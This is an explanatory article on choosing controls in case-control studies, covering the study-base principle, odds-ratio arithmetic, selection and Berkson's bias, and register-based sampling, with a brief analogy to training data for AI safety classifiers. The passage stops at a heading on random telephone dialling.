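# Choosing controls from the right source: selection bias and the study-base principle in case-control research and in safety classifiers

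## What a case-control study compares

Investigators use a case-control study to find out whether a disease is associated with a suspected cause, such as a drug, a habit or a gene variant. They collect a group of people who have the disease (the cases) and a second group (the controls), then compare how many people in each group had the suspected cause, which epidemiologists call the exposure. Breslow's handbook chapter *Case-Control Studies* traces the design back at least to 1843, when Guy compared the occupations of men who had pulmonary consumption with those of men who had other diseases. The design drew wide attention in 1950, when three groups of researchers, among them Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, used it to link cigarettes with lung cancer.

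Case-control studies are quick and cheap, and they work for diseases so rare that few other methods are practical. In 1971 a group led by Herbst used one to investigate an unusual outbreak of a vaginal cancer in young women, and eight cases were enough to point to the cause. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy, but none of the 32 mothers in the control group had used oestrogens while pregnant.

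A case-control comparison is valid if its controls reflect how common the exposure was in the population that produced the cases, and it can be badly misleading if they came from somewhere else. Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they train a safety classifier, a program that sorts material into harmful and benign, on harmful examples from one source and benign examples from another.

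### The two-by-two table and the odds ratio

*Case–control studies* (Vandenbroucke and Pearce, 2012) explains the arithmetic with an invented town where 120,000 women aged 15 to 45 have never had heart disease. Of these women, 40,000 take the contraceptive pill and 80,000 do not. Over one year, 12 women have a first heart attack, eight of them pill users and four non-users. The rate is 20 per 100,000 among users, four times the rate of 5 per 100,000 among non-users. To learn this directly, investigators would have to follow all 120,000 women and track who was taking the pill.

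A case-control study gives the same figure with 612 women. The investigators find the 12 cases in the town's coronary care units and ask a random sample of 600 women without heart disease whether they are on the pill. A third of the women in the town are users, so the sample will contain, on average, 200 users and 400 non-users. The table compares the sample with the full population, assuming for simplicity that the same women live in the town all year.

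| | Heart attack (all cases) | No heart attack, whole town | No heart attack, sample of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the pill | 8 | 39,992 | 200 |
| Does not take the pill | 4 | 79,996 | 400 |
| Odds of exposure | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column of counts and either of the other two make a two-by-two table of exposure against disease. The odds of exposure in a group are the number exposed divided by the number unexposed. The odds are 8/4, or 2, among the cases and 200/400, or 0.5, among the controls. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, here 4. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the pill was equally common in both groups, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it was less common among the cases.

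A comparison of pill use can reveal something about the risk of a heart attack, though early critics of the method objected that it could not. According to Breslow, the statistician Jerome Cornfield answered them in 1951. Let A and B be the numbers of exposed and unexposed people with the disease, and C and D the numbers of exposed and unexposed people without it. Investigators want to compare the odds of disease in the exposed, A/C, with the odds of disease in the unexposed, B/D. They observe the odds of exposure among people with the disease, A/B, and among people without it, C/D. Both (A/C)/(B/D) and (A/B)/(C/D) equal AD/BC, so the two comparisons give the same number.

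Sampling people without the disease can preserve their ratio of exposed to unexposed. If investigators draw a fraction *f* of them (one in 200, in the town), they count *f*C exposed and *f*D unexposed controls, and *f* cancels when they divide one by the other. This works only if exposed and unexposed people are equally likely to be sampled.

Sampling 600 controls instead of questioning every woman in the town also loses very little precision. The usual formula for the sampling variance of the log odds ratio adds the reciprocals of the four counts, here 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/200 + 1/400. The first two terms, which come from the cases, make up 98% of the total. With 600 controls the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 13.4, and questioning another 119,000 healthy women would only narrow it to about 1.2 to 13.3. Twelve heart attacks are too few for a firm estimate either way. When a disease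 is rare, nearly all the information comes from the cases, and a case-control study includes all of them.

Rarity once seemed necessary for another reason. Most readers want to know how many times as likely exposed people are to fall ill as unexposed people (the risk ratio). An odds ratio computed from controls who are still well at the end of the year is close to the risk ratio only when few people fall ill. In the town, the odds ratio is 4.0006 and the risk ratio is 4. If half of the pill users and an eighth of the non-users had heart attacks, the risk ratio would still be 4, but the odds ratio would be 7. Miettinen (1976), in *Estimability and estimation in case-referent studies*, showed that the ordinary case-control study of a chronic disease does not require the disease to be rare. If investigators draw the controls from people still at risk during the period in which the cases occur,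 the odds ratio estimates the ratio of the two incidence rates (new cases per person-year).

Vandenbroucke and Pearce cite a survey in which 82% of case-control studies of newly diagnosed disease sampled from a population with people moving in and out, such as the residents of a town. Such studies don't need to assume that the disease is rare, but either the exposure must stay about equally common throughout the study period or the investigators must choose controls at the same dates as the cases.

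### What the controls are for

In the invented town, the 600 controls are used to estimate how the population divides into 40,000 users and 80,000 non-users. Doll and Hill used real controls in this way in 1952, as Breslow recounts. Among men aged 45 to 64 in Greater London, they had 539 cases of lung cancer and 932 controls. Only two of the cases were non-smokers, compared with 38 of the controls. Government records showed 937,000 men of that age in Greater London and 1,474 deaths from lung cancer among them each year. Doll and Hill assumed that the controls had the same smoking habits as other London men, and that the cases had the same habits as the men who died of lung cancer. They could then estimate that about 38,000 of the 937,000 men were non-smokers, and that the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.14 per 1,000 for non-smokers and 2.95 per 1,000 for men who smoked 25 to 49 cigarettes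 a day. These rates would have been wrong if the controls had smoked more or less than other London men.

Controls have to represent the population that epidemiologists call the study base, or source population. The standard account is *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992), the first of three linked papers. It adopts Olli Miettinen's rule that cases and controls should be "representative of the same base experience", and defines the base as the set of persons, or of person-time, in which people with the disease become cases.

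The definition uses person-time because people join and leave the base. A woman who moves into the town in June belongs to the base from June, so a heart attack she had elsewhere in March would not make her a case. The base can even consist of scattered hours. In Vandenbroucke and Pearce's example of a study of car accidents and mobile phones, the time at risk is the time people spend driving. A control is a moment of driving without an accident, and the researchers ask whether the driver was on the phone at that moment.

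A practical test for any possible control is whether that person would have entered the study as a case if he or she had developed the disease. Miettinen and Karp (2012), in *Epidemiological Research*, describe people who pass this test as being in a "were-would" state, meaning that if the illness were to occur now, the study would detect it. The test selects different people than a search for "normal" people would. A woman with asthma who lives in the invented town passes, because a first heart attack would take her to one of the coronary care units that the investigators visit. A healthy woman of the same age in the next town fails if an ambulance would take her to a hospital outside the study. A resident who has already had a heart attack also fails, because the study includes only first attacks.

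Controls therefore do not have to be healthy. The study protocol *Deep clinical and biological phenotyping of the preterm birth* gives the demand for "healthy" or "normal" controls as an example of common sense that may be wrong. The population that produced the cases includes people with other illnesses, so the controls should too. A control can also become a case. If a woman serves as a control in March and has a heart attack in October, she counts in both groups, because in March she was part of the population at risk. Miettinen and Karp state that the controls, which they call the "base series", should represent the whole base, not only the part that stays free of the disease.

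Controls also do not have to resemble the general public. A survey of how common a disease is needs a representative sample of the country, but as Wacholder and colleagues point out, a study of cause and effect does not. Investigators may restrict a heart attack study to people who have already had one attack, perhaps because they expect the effect to be strongest in that group. The controls must then also be people with a previous attack. Applying an exclusion equally to cases and controls only changes the study base, but if it applies to the controls alone, the two groups no longer come from the same base.

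The idea developed over about three decades. In 1959 Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel wrote that a backward-looking study should aim to reach the same conclusions as a forward-looking one would have. Miettinen then made this aim workable with the concept of the study base. *The case-referent study* (1985), an article on the method in occupational health, credits the concept to Miettinen (1982), in *Design options in epidemiologic research*. Wacholder and colleagues turned it into practical advice on choosing controls. Investigators can define the base first, by area and dates, or start with the cases in a particular hospital and work back to the people who would have gone there if they had the disease.

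### Selection bias, confounding and measurement error

An odds ratio can be wrong because of the choice of controls, a third factor confounded with the exposure, or inaccurate information about who was exposed. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

Control selection bias is error that occurs when the exposure is more or less common among the controls than in the study base. Wacholder and colleagues give the example of recruitment by telephone, which tends to leave out poor people who have no phone. Suppose that in the invented town poor women take the pill less often than others. A telephone sample would then contain too many users, making the odds of exposure among the controls too high and the odds ratio too low. If poverty were unrelated to pill use, leaving these women out would not cause this bias. Investigators who know what has skewed the sample,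 and have measured it, can often correct for it in the analysis, but Wacholder and colleagues warn that selection bias can be quite difficult to recognise.

Confounding can occur even when the controls are a perfect random sample of the base. It arises when another cause of the disease is more or less common among the exposed than among the unexposed. Suppose the investigators add the town's 120,000 men to the study, and 60 of them have heart attacks. The unexposed group now has 64 heart attacks among 200,000 people, or 32 per 100,000, against 20 per 100,000 among pill users. The pill appears to protect the heart, even though the controls represent the base correctly, because being male raises the risk and no man takes the pill. Comparing women only with women restores the ratio of 4.

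With measurement error, a study includes the right people but records the wrong exposure for some of them, so a better sample of controls would not correct it. In a numerical example from Wacholder and colleagues, 800 of 1,000 cases and 400 of 1,000 controls were truly exposed, which gives an odds ratio of 6. If the records misclassify one in five of the exposed and one in five of the unexposed in both groups, the study counts 680 exposed cases and 440 exposed controls, and the odds ratio drops to 2.7.

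Wacholder and colleagues give one principle of comparability to address each of these errors. The study base principle guards against selection bias by requiring investigators to make every comparison within the base. The deconfounding principle requires them to keep other causes of the disease from distorting the comparison. Investigators can adjust for causes they have measured, so this principle matters in choosing controls mainly for unmeasured causes. The comparable accuracy principle requires information about exposure to be equally accurate for cases and controls, so that a difference in accuracy cannot by itself produce a finding.

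A fourth principle, efficiency, limits how far investigators can pursue the other three. A study should yield as much information as possible for a fixed amount of time and money. For example, using the cases' siblings as controls reduces confounding by inherited risk, because siblings share many of their genes. But if siblings also share the habit under study, such as smoking, then in most pairs both will smoke or neither will. Those pairs contribute nothing to an estimate of the effect of smoking, so the study yields much less information for the money spent.

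According to the paper, a study is more credible the more closely it meets the three principles of comparability, but the principles are not a test of whether a study is up to standard. The paper compares perfect adherence to perfect experimental conditions in a laboratory, and notes that the principles sometimes conflict. It argues that studying a particular exposure and disease is often impossible without a minor violation, and that such a study can still be valuable, particularly when investigators can work out how large an error the violation could have caused.

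## How the wrong source of controls changes the result

In the invented town, the sampling fraction *f* cancelled out because the investigators sampled pill users and non-users at the same rate. If exposed and unexposed people have different chances of entering a study, the odds ratio can be wrong, and a formula gives the size of the error.

### The selection-probability formula

The true odds ratio is again AD/BC, where A and B count the exposed and unexposed people with the disease, and C and D those without it. Now give each group its own probability of entering the study: *a* for exposed cases, *b* for unexposed cases, *c* for exposed controls and *d* for unexposed controls. On average the study will contain *a*A exposed cases, *b*B unexposed cases, *c*C exposed controls and *d*D unexposed controls. Its odds ratio is therefore

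(*a*A × *d*D) / (*b*B × *c*C) = (AD/BC) × (*ad*/*bc*).

The observed odds ratio is the true one multiplied by *ad*/*bc*. This factor equals 1 when *a*/*b* equals *c*/*d*, that is, when exposure changes the chance of selection by the same proportion among cases as among controls. Sampling cases more heavily than controls does not by itself bias the odds ratio. In the town, *a* and *b* were both 1 and *c* and *d* were both about 1/200, so *a*/*b* and *c*/*d* were both 1.

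The factor can be 1 even when exposure affects selection. Wacholder and colleagues describe a study of occupational risks in which the investigators consider leaving out cases from small hospitals for convenience. If those hospitals mainly serve rural communities, the remaining cases will include too many people with urban jobs. Suppose the study includes 90% of the cases with urban jobs and 60% of the other cases. With a random sample of the population as controls, the factor is 0.9/0.6, so the odds ratio would be 1.5 even if urban jobs had no effect on the disease. Controls from the same large hospitals might overrepresent urban jobs to the same degree. If so, *c*/*d* would also be 1.5, the factor would be 1, and the bias would disappear. A random sample of the population would then be the worse control group, because the cases are not a representative sample of the people who fell ill.

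Often the cases are complete, or at least a fair sample, and only the controls are in doubt. Then *a* equals *b*, and the factor reduces to *d*/*c*. Since the exposure odds among the controls are *c*C/*d*D, the formula becomes

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (exposure odds in the study base / exposure odds in the control source).

This form also covers controls from outside the study base. The odds ratio is too high if the controls have less exposure than the study base, and too low if they have more.

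Differences in willingness to take part can be large enough to distort a study's result. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, cites a postal survey of American veterans in which 85% of non-smokers but only 67% of cigarette smokers returned the questionnaire within 30 days. If a study of smoking recruited all of its cases but obtained controls at those two rates, the odds ratio would be multiplied by 0.85/0.67, or 1.27. Smoking would then appear to raise the odds of even an unrelated disease by about a quarter.

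An error in the other direction can arise when the controls have a disease that the exposure also causes. *Joint Effect of Genes and Environment Distorted by Selection Biases* (Wacholder, Chatterjee and Hartge, 2002) describes a hypothetical study of lung cancer whose controls are patients with cardiovascular disease. Smoking triples the risk of cardiovascular disease in the example, so the odds of smoking are three times as high among the controls as in the study base, and the odds ratio for smoking and lung cancer falls from its true value of 15 to 5. The same controls can still give the right result for a different exposure. In the same study, the odds ratio for a gene variant that has no effect on cardiovascular disease is 3 with either these controls or correctly chosen ones.

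### Why a larger study does not help

Suppose 30% of the people in a study base have an exposure that has no effect on the disease. Of 200 cases, 60 are exposed, as expected. A proper sample of 400 controls would contain about 120 exposed people, and the odds ratio would be 1. The investigators instead recruit 400 controls from a source where only 20% of people are exposed, and find 80. The exposure odds are 60/140 among the cases and 80/320 among the controls, so the odds ratio is 1.71. The second form of the formula gives the same figure, because the exposure odds are 0.43 in the base and 0.25 in the control source.

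The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the variance formula used for the town, is 1.16 to 2.53. It excludes 1, so many readers would take the result as evidence that the exposure is harmful. The table shows the results of keeping the same two sources and changing only the number of people.

| Cases (exposed) | Controls (exposed) | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (15) | 100 (20) | 1.71 | 0.79 to 3.73 |
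| 200 (60) | 400 (80) | 1.71 | 1.16 to 2.53 |
| 2,000 (600) | 4,000 (800) | 1.71 | 1.52 to 1.94 |

The true value is 1 in every row. The smallest study is the least misleading because its interval is wide enough to include 1. With 6,000 people, the interval is narrow and lies well away from 1. More data makes the wrong answer look more certain because a confidence interval accounts only for chance in drawing people from the sources the investigators used, not for how much those sources differ from the study base.

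### Berkson's argument about hospital patients

In the 1940s some doctors believed that diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gall bladder, were related, and some surgeons removed the gall bladder to treat diabetes. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician who led the statistics division at the Mayo Clinic, thought that hospital records could make the two diseases look related when they were not. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) begins by comparing a hospital study with a laboratory experiment. The two produce similar tables, but their groups form in different ways. An experimenter divides the animals into two groups and then treats one of them, whereas hospital patients already have their diseases and are already in the hospital by the time a statistician tabulates their records.

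*A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy* (Snoep, Morabia and colleagues, 2014) describes Berkson's example as a case-control study. The exposure is cholecystitis, the cases are hospital patients with diabetes, and the controls are hospital patients with refractive errors such as short sight.

Berkson's argument starts from a population in which these conditions are unrelated, so cholecystitis is equally common among people with diabetes and people with refractive errors. A study of the whole population would give an odds ratio of 1.

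Each condition has its own independent chance of bringing a person into the hospital. If someone has two conditions, with chances *s* and *t*, that person stays out of the hospital with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*) and is admitted with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*). This is higher than either chance alone, so people with two conditions are over-represented among the patients.

The over-representation generally isn't equally strong among cases and controls, so it doesn't cancel out. Cholecystitis raises the chance of admission proportionally more for people whose other condition seldom needs a hospital than for people who would probably have been admitted anyway. It is therefore more common in one group of patients than in the other, even though it was equally common in both groups before admission.

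*An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* describes the mechanism using the hospitalisation rates for the study disease, the control disease, and the separate effect of the exposure. Suppose the study disease sends half of the people who have it to hospital, the control disease sends a tenth, and a separate condition caused by the exposure sends a fifth of exposed people. The table applies these rates to 1,000 people with the study disease and 1,000 with the control disease, with half of each group exposed.

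| Group | Chance of admission | In the population | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study disease, exposed | 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 500 | 300 |
| Study disease, unexposed | 0.50 | 500 | 250 |
| Control disease, exposed | 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 | 500 | 140 |
| Control disease, unexposed | 0.10 | 500 | 50 |

In the population the odds ratio is 1. In the hospital the exposure odds are 300/250, or 1.2, among the cases and 140/50, or 2.8, among the controls. The odds ratio there is 0.43, so an exposure with no effect on the disease appears to protect against it. The selection probabilities give the same result, since (0.60 × 0.10)/(0.50 × 0.28) is 0.43. If the exposure doubled the odds of disease, the odds ratio in the hospital would be 0.86, and a harmful exposure would appear protective. Including every patient with either disease would not change these results.

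The direction of the error depends on which disease has the higher admission rate. If a tenth of people with the study disease were admitted, compared with half of those with the control disease, the factor would be 2.33, and an exposure with no effect would look harmful. The factor would be 1 if both diseases had the same admission rate, or if the exposure never sent anyone to the hospital. Without assuming that exposure and disease are independent in the population, Walter (1980) similarly concluded in *Berkson's bias and its control in epidemiologic studies* that the bias may be negligible if the exposure is not a direct cause of hospitalisation.

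Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* simplifies the gall bladder example by using all the other patients as controls. It assumes, as Berkson did, that 1% of people have diabetes and 3% have cholecystitis, in a population of one million. Each condition gives a 5% chance of appearing in the hospital sample, while people with neither condition have a 1% chance. In the sample, about 13% of the patients without diabetes have cholecystitis, but fewer than 6% of those with diabetes do, which gives a selection factor of 0.39. The difference arises because patients without diabetes are in the hospital for some other reason, and that reason is often cholecystitis.

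### Selection as a common effect

Epidemiologists now often explain Berkson's bias with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The diagram for the hospital example is

exposure → admission to the hospital ← disease.

The exposure and the disease don't affect each other, so no arrow joins them. Both affect admission, which makes admission a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. The exposure and the disease are unrelated in the whole population, but they can become related among people who all have the same value of the collider, such as hospital patients. A patient who lacks one cause of admission is more likely to have another.

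The same pattern occurs outside medicine. Downey uses scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, from a survey of people born in the early 1980s. Among about 1,400 test takers, the correlation between math and verbal scores is 0.73, so people who do well on one part tend to do well on the other. Downey then imagines a university that admits anyone with a combined score of at least 1,320. Among the 95 people who qualify, the correlation is about −0.3, because anyone with a fairly low verbal score needed a high math score to get in.

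The diagram also applies when controls come from the wrong source, even if no hospital is involved. A case-control study always selects people partly by disease, so an arrow runs from disease to selection. If the exposure also affects selection, selection is a common effect of exposure and disease. The link between exposure and selection can be indirect, as in the town's telephone sample, where it ran through poverty.

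A causal diagram shows where bias could arise, but not its size or direction. For example, if exposure doubles the chance of selection for both cases and controls, both arrows are present but *ad*/*bc* is still 1. *Selection Bias Without Colliders (2017)* points out that selection bias can also arise without a collider, when a study is restricted by a factor that predicts the outcome but is independent of the exposure. This happens only under some conditions, one of which is that the exposure affects the outcome.

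### How much Berkson's bias matters in practice

For about three decades, the evidence for Berkson's bias was almost entirely mathematical. In a 1974 review quoted by Sackett, Sartwell wrote that its practical importance "has not been established". Morabia and Abel (2002) note that teachers routinely covered the bias for years before anyone demonstrated it with data. They add that Berkson had used such ideas to criticise the findings of epidemiologists, who later made selection bias a core concept of their field.

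*An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, published by Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues in 1978, was the first well-known test. It used household interviews that asked random samples of the general population about their illnesses and recent hospital stays. The researchers could therefore calculate one odds ratio for everyone interviewed and another for only those who had been in hospital during the previous six months. Sackett, one of the researchers, gives the counts for two pairs of conditions, the first being respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement.

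| | Everyone | In hospital in the previous six months | Share in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Respiratory disease only | 207 | 15 | 7% |
| Bone or movement disease only | 184 | 18 | 10% |
| Neither | 2,376 | 219 | 9% |
| Odds ratio | 1.06 | 4.06 | |

The two diseases were almost unrelated among the 2,784 people interviewed, but strongly associated among the 257 who had been in hospital. Using the shares in the last column as the selection probabilities gives an *ad*/*bc* of 3.8, which accounts for the whole change in the odds ratio. For the second pair, fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the odds ratio fell instead, from 1.89 in the general population to 0.37 among the hospital patients.

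These results are weaker evidence than the odds ratios suggest. In the first comparison, only five hospital patients had both diseases, and the 95% confidence interval around 4.06 runs from about 1.3 to 12.4. In the second, only one hospital patient had both conditions, and the interval around 0.37 runs from about 0.05 to 2.8, which includes the population figure of 1.89. If one more person with both conditions had been in hospital, the odds ratio would have been about 0.7. Sackett also presents the two pairs as examples from a larger set of comparisons, and a large set can produce striking examples by chance.

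The first comparison does not fit Berkson's mechanism well either. People with only respiratory disease were no more likely to have been in hospital than people with neither disease, and people with only bone or movement disease were barely more likely. Catalog of Bias, an online reference on errors in medical research, nevertheless uses these data to illustrate a collider and describes the two diseases as independent causes of hospitalisation. If the diseases had acted independently, as Berkson assumed, about one of the 17 people with both would have been in hospital, rather than five, and the odds ratio would have stayed close to 1. Either the difference was due to chance, or having both diseases led to hospital stays far more often than the separate rates would predict.

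Sackett's definition of the bias, which he calls "admission rate bias", allows for such a combined effect. It includes anything that makes admission rates differ, such as the burden of symptoms, access to care or the popularity of an institution. Berkson's paper dealt mainly with what happens when separate chances of admission combine. The survey is therefore some evidence that associations among hospital patients can differ from those in the population, but little evidence for the specific mechanism Berkson proposed.

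Autopsy studies include only people who have died, so a fatal disease raises the chance of inclusion. *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician's account of work with the physician Willem van der Linden, describes a published claim, based on autopsies, that arteriosclerosis and cancer were negatively correlated. The two men used a simple numerical example to show that different risks of death could produce this pattern even if the diseases were unrelated among the living. The example made selection a plausible explanation but could not prove that it was the cause. Conn, Snyder and Atterbury (1979), in *The Berkson bias in action*, examined the same problem in cirrhosis and bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart. They cite Mainland's earlier finding that two lethal diseases occur together at autopsy less often than their separate frequencies would predict.

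People disagree about the importance of Berkson's bias partly because they use the name differently. Peritz (1984), in *Berkson's bias revisited*, observed that the name, when used loosely for any distortion among hospital patients, refers to a special case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population differs from the association within its parts. Snoep and colleagues reviewed the history of the debate, analysed the problem with causal diagrams, and concluded that Berkson's bias has very limited impact, if any.

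The invented hospital example shows how the effect could be so small. The factor was 0.43 because the exposure alone sent a fifth of exposed people to the hospital and the two diseases had very different admission rates. If the exposure sent only 2% of exposed people there, the factor would be 0.86. If it still sent a fifth, but the study disease sent 95% of its patients and the control disease 90%, the factor would be 0.99. Many exposures, such as an occupation or a blood group, rarely send anyone to the hospital directly. Hospital controls can still give a wrong result even if Berkson's mechanism has little effect. In the lung cancer example of 2002, smoking distorted the result by causing the disease that put the controls in the hospital, and that error would remain even if every patient with either disease were admitted.

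Investigators seldom know the four selection probabilities, so they usually cannot calculate the factor for their own study. Berkson saw no ready way to correct the association without obtaining "data which would themselves answer the primary question". Later methods can at least put limits on the error, using outside information or plausible ranges for the probabilities. Sackett noted that a survey of the general population would avoid admission rate bias but lose the savings in time and cost.

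## Defining the study base and finding people who belong to it

Investigators can rarely calculate the selection factor once a study is over, so they have to choose controls in a way that keeps it close to 1. Before recruiting anyone, they write down how a person becomes a case, from the first symptom to the entry in the study's records. Then they write down who could have become a case by that route, and between which dates. They look for a list of those people, or another way to sample them, only after completing both steps.

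In the invented town, the route runs from a heart attack to one of the coronary care units where the investigators look for cases. The people who could have taken it are women aged 15 to 45 who lived in the town during the year and had never had heart disease. The investigators could find them through a town register that lists dates of birth and dates of moving in and out. Writing down the route can also reveal a gap, because a woman who dies of a heart attack at home never reaches a care unit. The investigators must either search death certificates as well or accept that they are studying only heart attacks in women who survive long enough to reach hospital.

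### Primary and secondary bases

The investigators in the town chose a population first and then searched it for heart attacks. Miettinen called a base chosen this way a primary base. Area and dates usually define it, but membership of an organisation can too. Course slides from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) give members of the Kaiser Permanente health plan as an example.

With a secondary base, investigators choose the cases first and then define the base from them. The cases might be every patient whom one hospital diagnosed with the disease during a year. The base is then everyone whom that hospital would have diagnosed if they had developed the disease that year, but nobody keeps a list of these people.

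Wacholder and colleagues describe a trade-off between primary and secondary bases. With a primary base, investigators know whom to sample as controls but may fail to find all the cases. With a secondary base, they have all the cases by definition but may not be able to tell whether a particular person belongs to the base. Either way, the cases must be everyone in the base who develops the disease, or a random sample of them.

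Mapping where the cases live does not turn a secondary base into a primary one. CTSpedia's *Secondary Study Base*, a page in an online reference for clinical researchers, gives a hypothetical example in which investigators plot the home addresses of one San Francisco hospital's cases and draw a boundary around them. Many other people inside the boundary probably had the same disease and went to other hospitals. A random sample of residents would therefore include people who would never have become cases in the study, and the investigators could not tell how these people differ from those who would have chosen the study hospital.

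According to CTSpedia, the threats to validity are generally much greater with a secondary base. Preferring a primary base is a reasonable default, but it depends on finding nearly all the cases in that base. In the earlier example of urban jobs, the investigators randomly sampled the population of a well-defined area but still got the wrong answer because they left out the cases from small hospitals.

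### When the base is hard to identify

A referral hospital treats patients whom other doctors send to it, often from far away. UCSF is a major referral centre for brain tumours, and CTSpedia discusses possible controls for its patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Patients referred to UCSF with a different neurological disease would be suitable if they would also have come there with a glioma. Patients of a similar referral clinic elsewhere are another possibility, but most of them would presumably have gone to their own clinic with a glioma, which puts them outside the study base. The investigators could also pick a random address on the block across the street from each case, but they would have to assume that a neighbour with a glioma would have come to UCSF too. CTSpedia warns that this may not be true.

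Referral can select an unusual group even within one area. Wacholder and colleagues cite a study of people with multiple sclerosis whose doctors had referred them to an academic centre about 60 miles away. The referred patients differed in demographics and disease severity from patients at the centre who came from the same area without a referral.

Some diseases are diagnosed only in people who seek help. An infertile man will enter a study of male infertility only if he is trying to have children and sees a doctor about it. A primary base is unworkable here because most infertile men in any area would never be identified. Wacholder and colleagues recommend a secondary base of men who would seek help if they were infertile. If investigators drew controls from all men instead, anything that makes men more likely to see a doctor, such as a high income, could appear to cause infertility.

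Researchers can find men who would seek help by recruiting the husbands of women diagnosed with infertility at a clinic. These couples have already sought treatment, as the cases have. But the husbands are poor controls for studying sexually transmitted disease. Such infections can cause pelvic inflammatory disease, which can make a woman infertile, and her husband is more likely than other men to have had the infection.

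If investigators recruit controls several years after the cases fell ill, the population may have changed. They can exclude people who moved into a neighbourhood after the diagnosis, since those people were not part of the base, but they will still miss those who have since moved away or died. Wacholder and colleagues suggest reconstructing the old neighbourhood from property tax records, old directories sorted by address and the memories of long-term residents. Investigators with access to old population records can avoid the problem. In one Swiss study of childhood cancer, investigators took each case's controls from the national census corresponding to the year of diagnosis.

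Sometimes investigators cannot sample the most informative base. To find out whether an earlier abortion raises the risk of an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the womb, they would ideally sample women who conceive. But some women miscarry without knowing they were pregnant. If an earlier abortion made unnoticed miscarriages more common, the sample would miss a larger share of pregnancies among women who had had one. Investigators could instead sample women who are trying to conceive, but would then find it hard to separate causes of ectopic pregnancy from causes of conception.

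### Population registers and the roster rule

When a complete list, or roster, of the base exists, investigators can draw a random sample from it. Wacholder and colleagues mention the yearly lists of residents that Massachusetts and several European and Asian countries compile by law, the electoral lists of Britain and Canada, birth certificates for studies of children, and the files of Medicare, the health insurance programme that covered about 98% of Americans aged 65 and over. Investigators have to assume that the list is complete and up to date, or at least that its errors are unrelated to the exposure. The list fails if it omits people who can still become cases or includes people who have died or moved away.

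Registers can remove the need to contact anyone. *The association between air pollution exposure and childhood cancer* (Oqba, Cascant Ortolano and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 studies, 19 of them case-control. One linked California's cancer registry to its birth records and compared 2,782 children who had acute lymphoblastic leukaemia with 139,100 others. The investigators did not approach the families, so nobody could refuse to take part. In an Italian study that used questionnaires, nearly all the families of cases took part, but only 70.8% of the families of controls did.

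Birth records define a base of children born in the state, so a child who leaves at age two stays on the list even though the state's cancer registry would no longer record a later leukaemia. If families near busy roads leave the state more often than others, the controls will include too many children with high exposure to traffic.

The review also shows how easily people can misjudge who belongs to a base. One Tehran study left out children who had moved to the city for treatment after their diagnosis. This exclusion is correct for a base of Tehran residents, because these children lived elsewhere at diagnosis and the investigators could not have chosen them as controls then. Oqba and colleagues nevertheless list it among the study's difficulties, saying it may skew the study population. Another Tehran study used randomly generated controls instead of a real population. If a computer scatters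 such controls evenly over a map, they reflect the average pollution across the city's land, which may differ from the pollution where its children live.

Cases and controls often come from different lists. A disease registry may supply the cases and an electoral list the controls, but some cases may not be citizens and so could not have been on the electoral list. Wacholder and colleagues say investigators should drop any case who is not on the list that supplies the controls.

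To see why the rule works, suppose 10% of the men in a town are missing from its voter list, and 60% of these men drink heavily, compared with 20% of the men on the list. Drinking has no effect on the disease, and men on and off the list get the disease at the same rate.

| | Heavy drinkers | Other men | Exposure odds | Odds ratio against controls from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls from the list | 200 | 800 | 0.25 | |
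| All 1,000 cases | 240 | 760 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| The 900 cases on the list | 180 | 720 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Dropping the 100 unlisted cases removes the false association. It also changes the study base from all the men in the town to the men on its voter list, so the result may not apply to men not on the list.

### The Izhevsk study

In the 1990s and early 2000s, many Russian men died young, and researchers suspected alcohol. *Identifying the determinants of premature mortality in Russia* (Tomkins, Shkolnikov and colleagues, 2007) describes a case-control study of men aged 25 to 54 in Izhevsk, an industrial city of 650,000 people near the Ural mountains. The cases were men who had died of any cause in a two-year period between 2003 and 2005. The investigators could identify all of them because the city's registration bureau records every death. The controls were living men from the city's computerised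 voter lists, which gave dates of birth, so the two groups could be matched by age.

Because the cases were dead, interviewers questioned someone who had lived with each man, usually his wife. They did the same for the controls so that the information on both groups came from the same kind of source. The study excluded men who lived alone because nobody could answer for them, which removed 415 of the 2,837 eligible deaths and narrowed the study base to men who lived with someone. After refusals and wrong addresses, the study had 1,750 cases and 1,750 controls.

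A man could die in Izhevsk, and so become a case, without being on the voter list. The investigators therefore searched the list for each dead man and repeated their analyses using only the cases they found there. An earlier study in the same region, from 1998–99, had also linked heavy drinking to early death, but its investigators had not checked whether the cases were on the list that supplied the controls. Tomkins and colleagues count this among the weaknesses that cast doubt on its findings. They describe the later study's check but do not give the odds ratios from the restricted analyses, so the paper does not show how much the unlisted men affected the result.

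The published counts allow a rough calculation. Among the men whose informants gave a clear answer, 717 of 1,705 cases and 135 of 1,725 controls had drunk surrogates, which are manufactured products that contain alcohol but are not meant for drinking. The crude odds ratio is about 8.5. If surrogates did no harm and men missing from the list died at the same rate as the others, about 37% of the men in the base would have to be missing, and all of them would have to drink surrogates, to produce the whole association. A smaller share would be enough if the missing men died more often for other reasons. Gaps in the list are therefore unlikely to explain the whole association, but they could have changed its size.

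### Random telephone dialling

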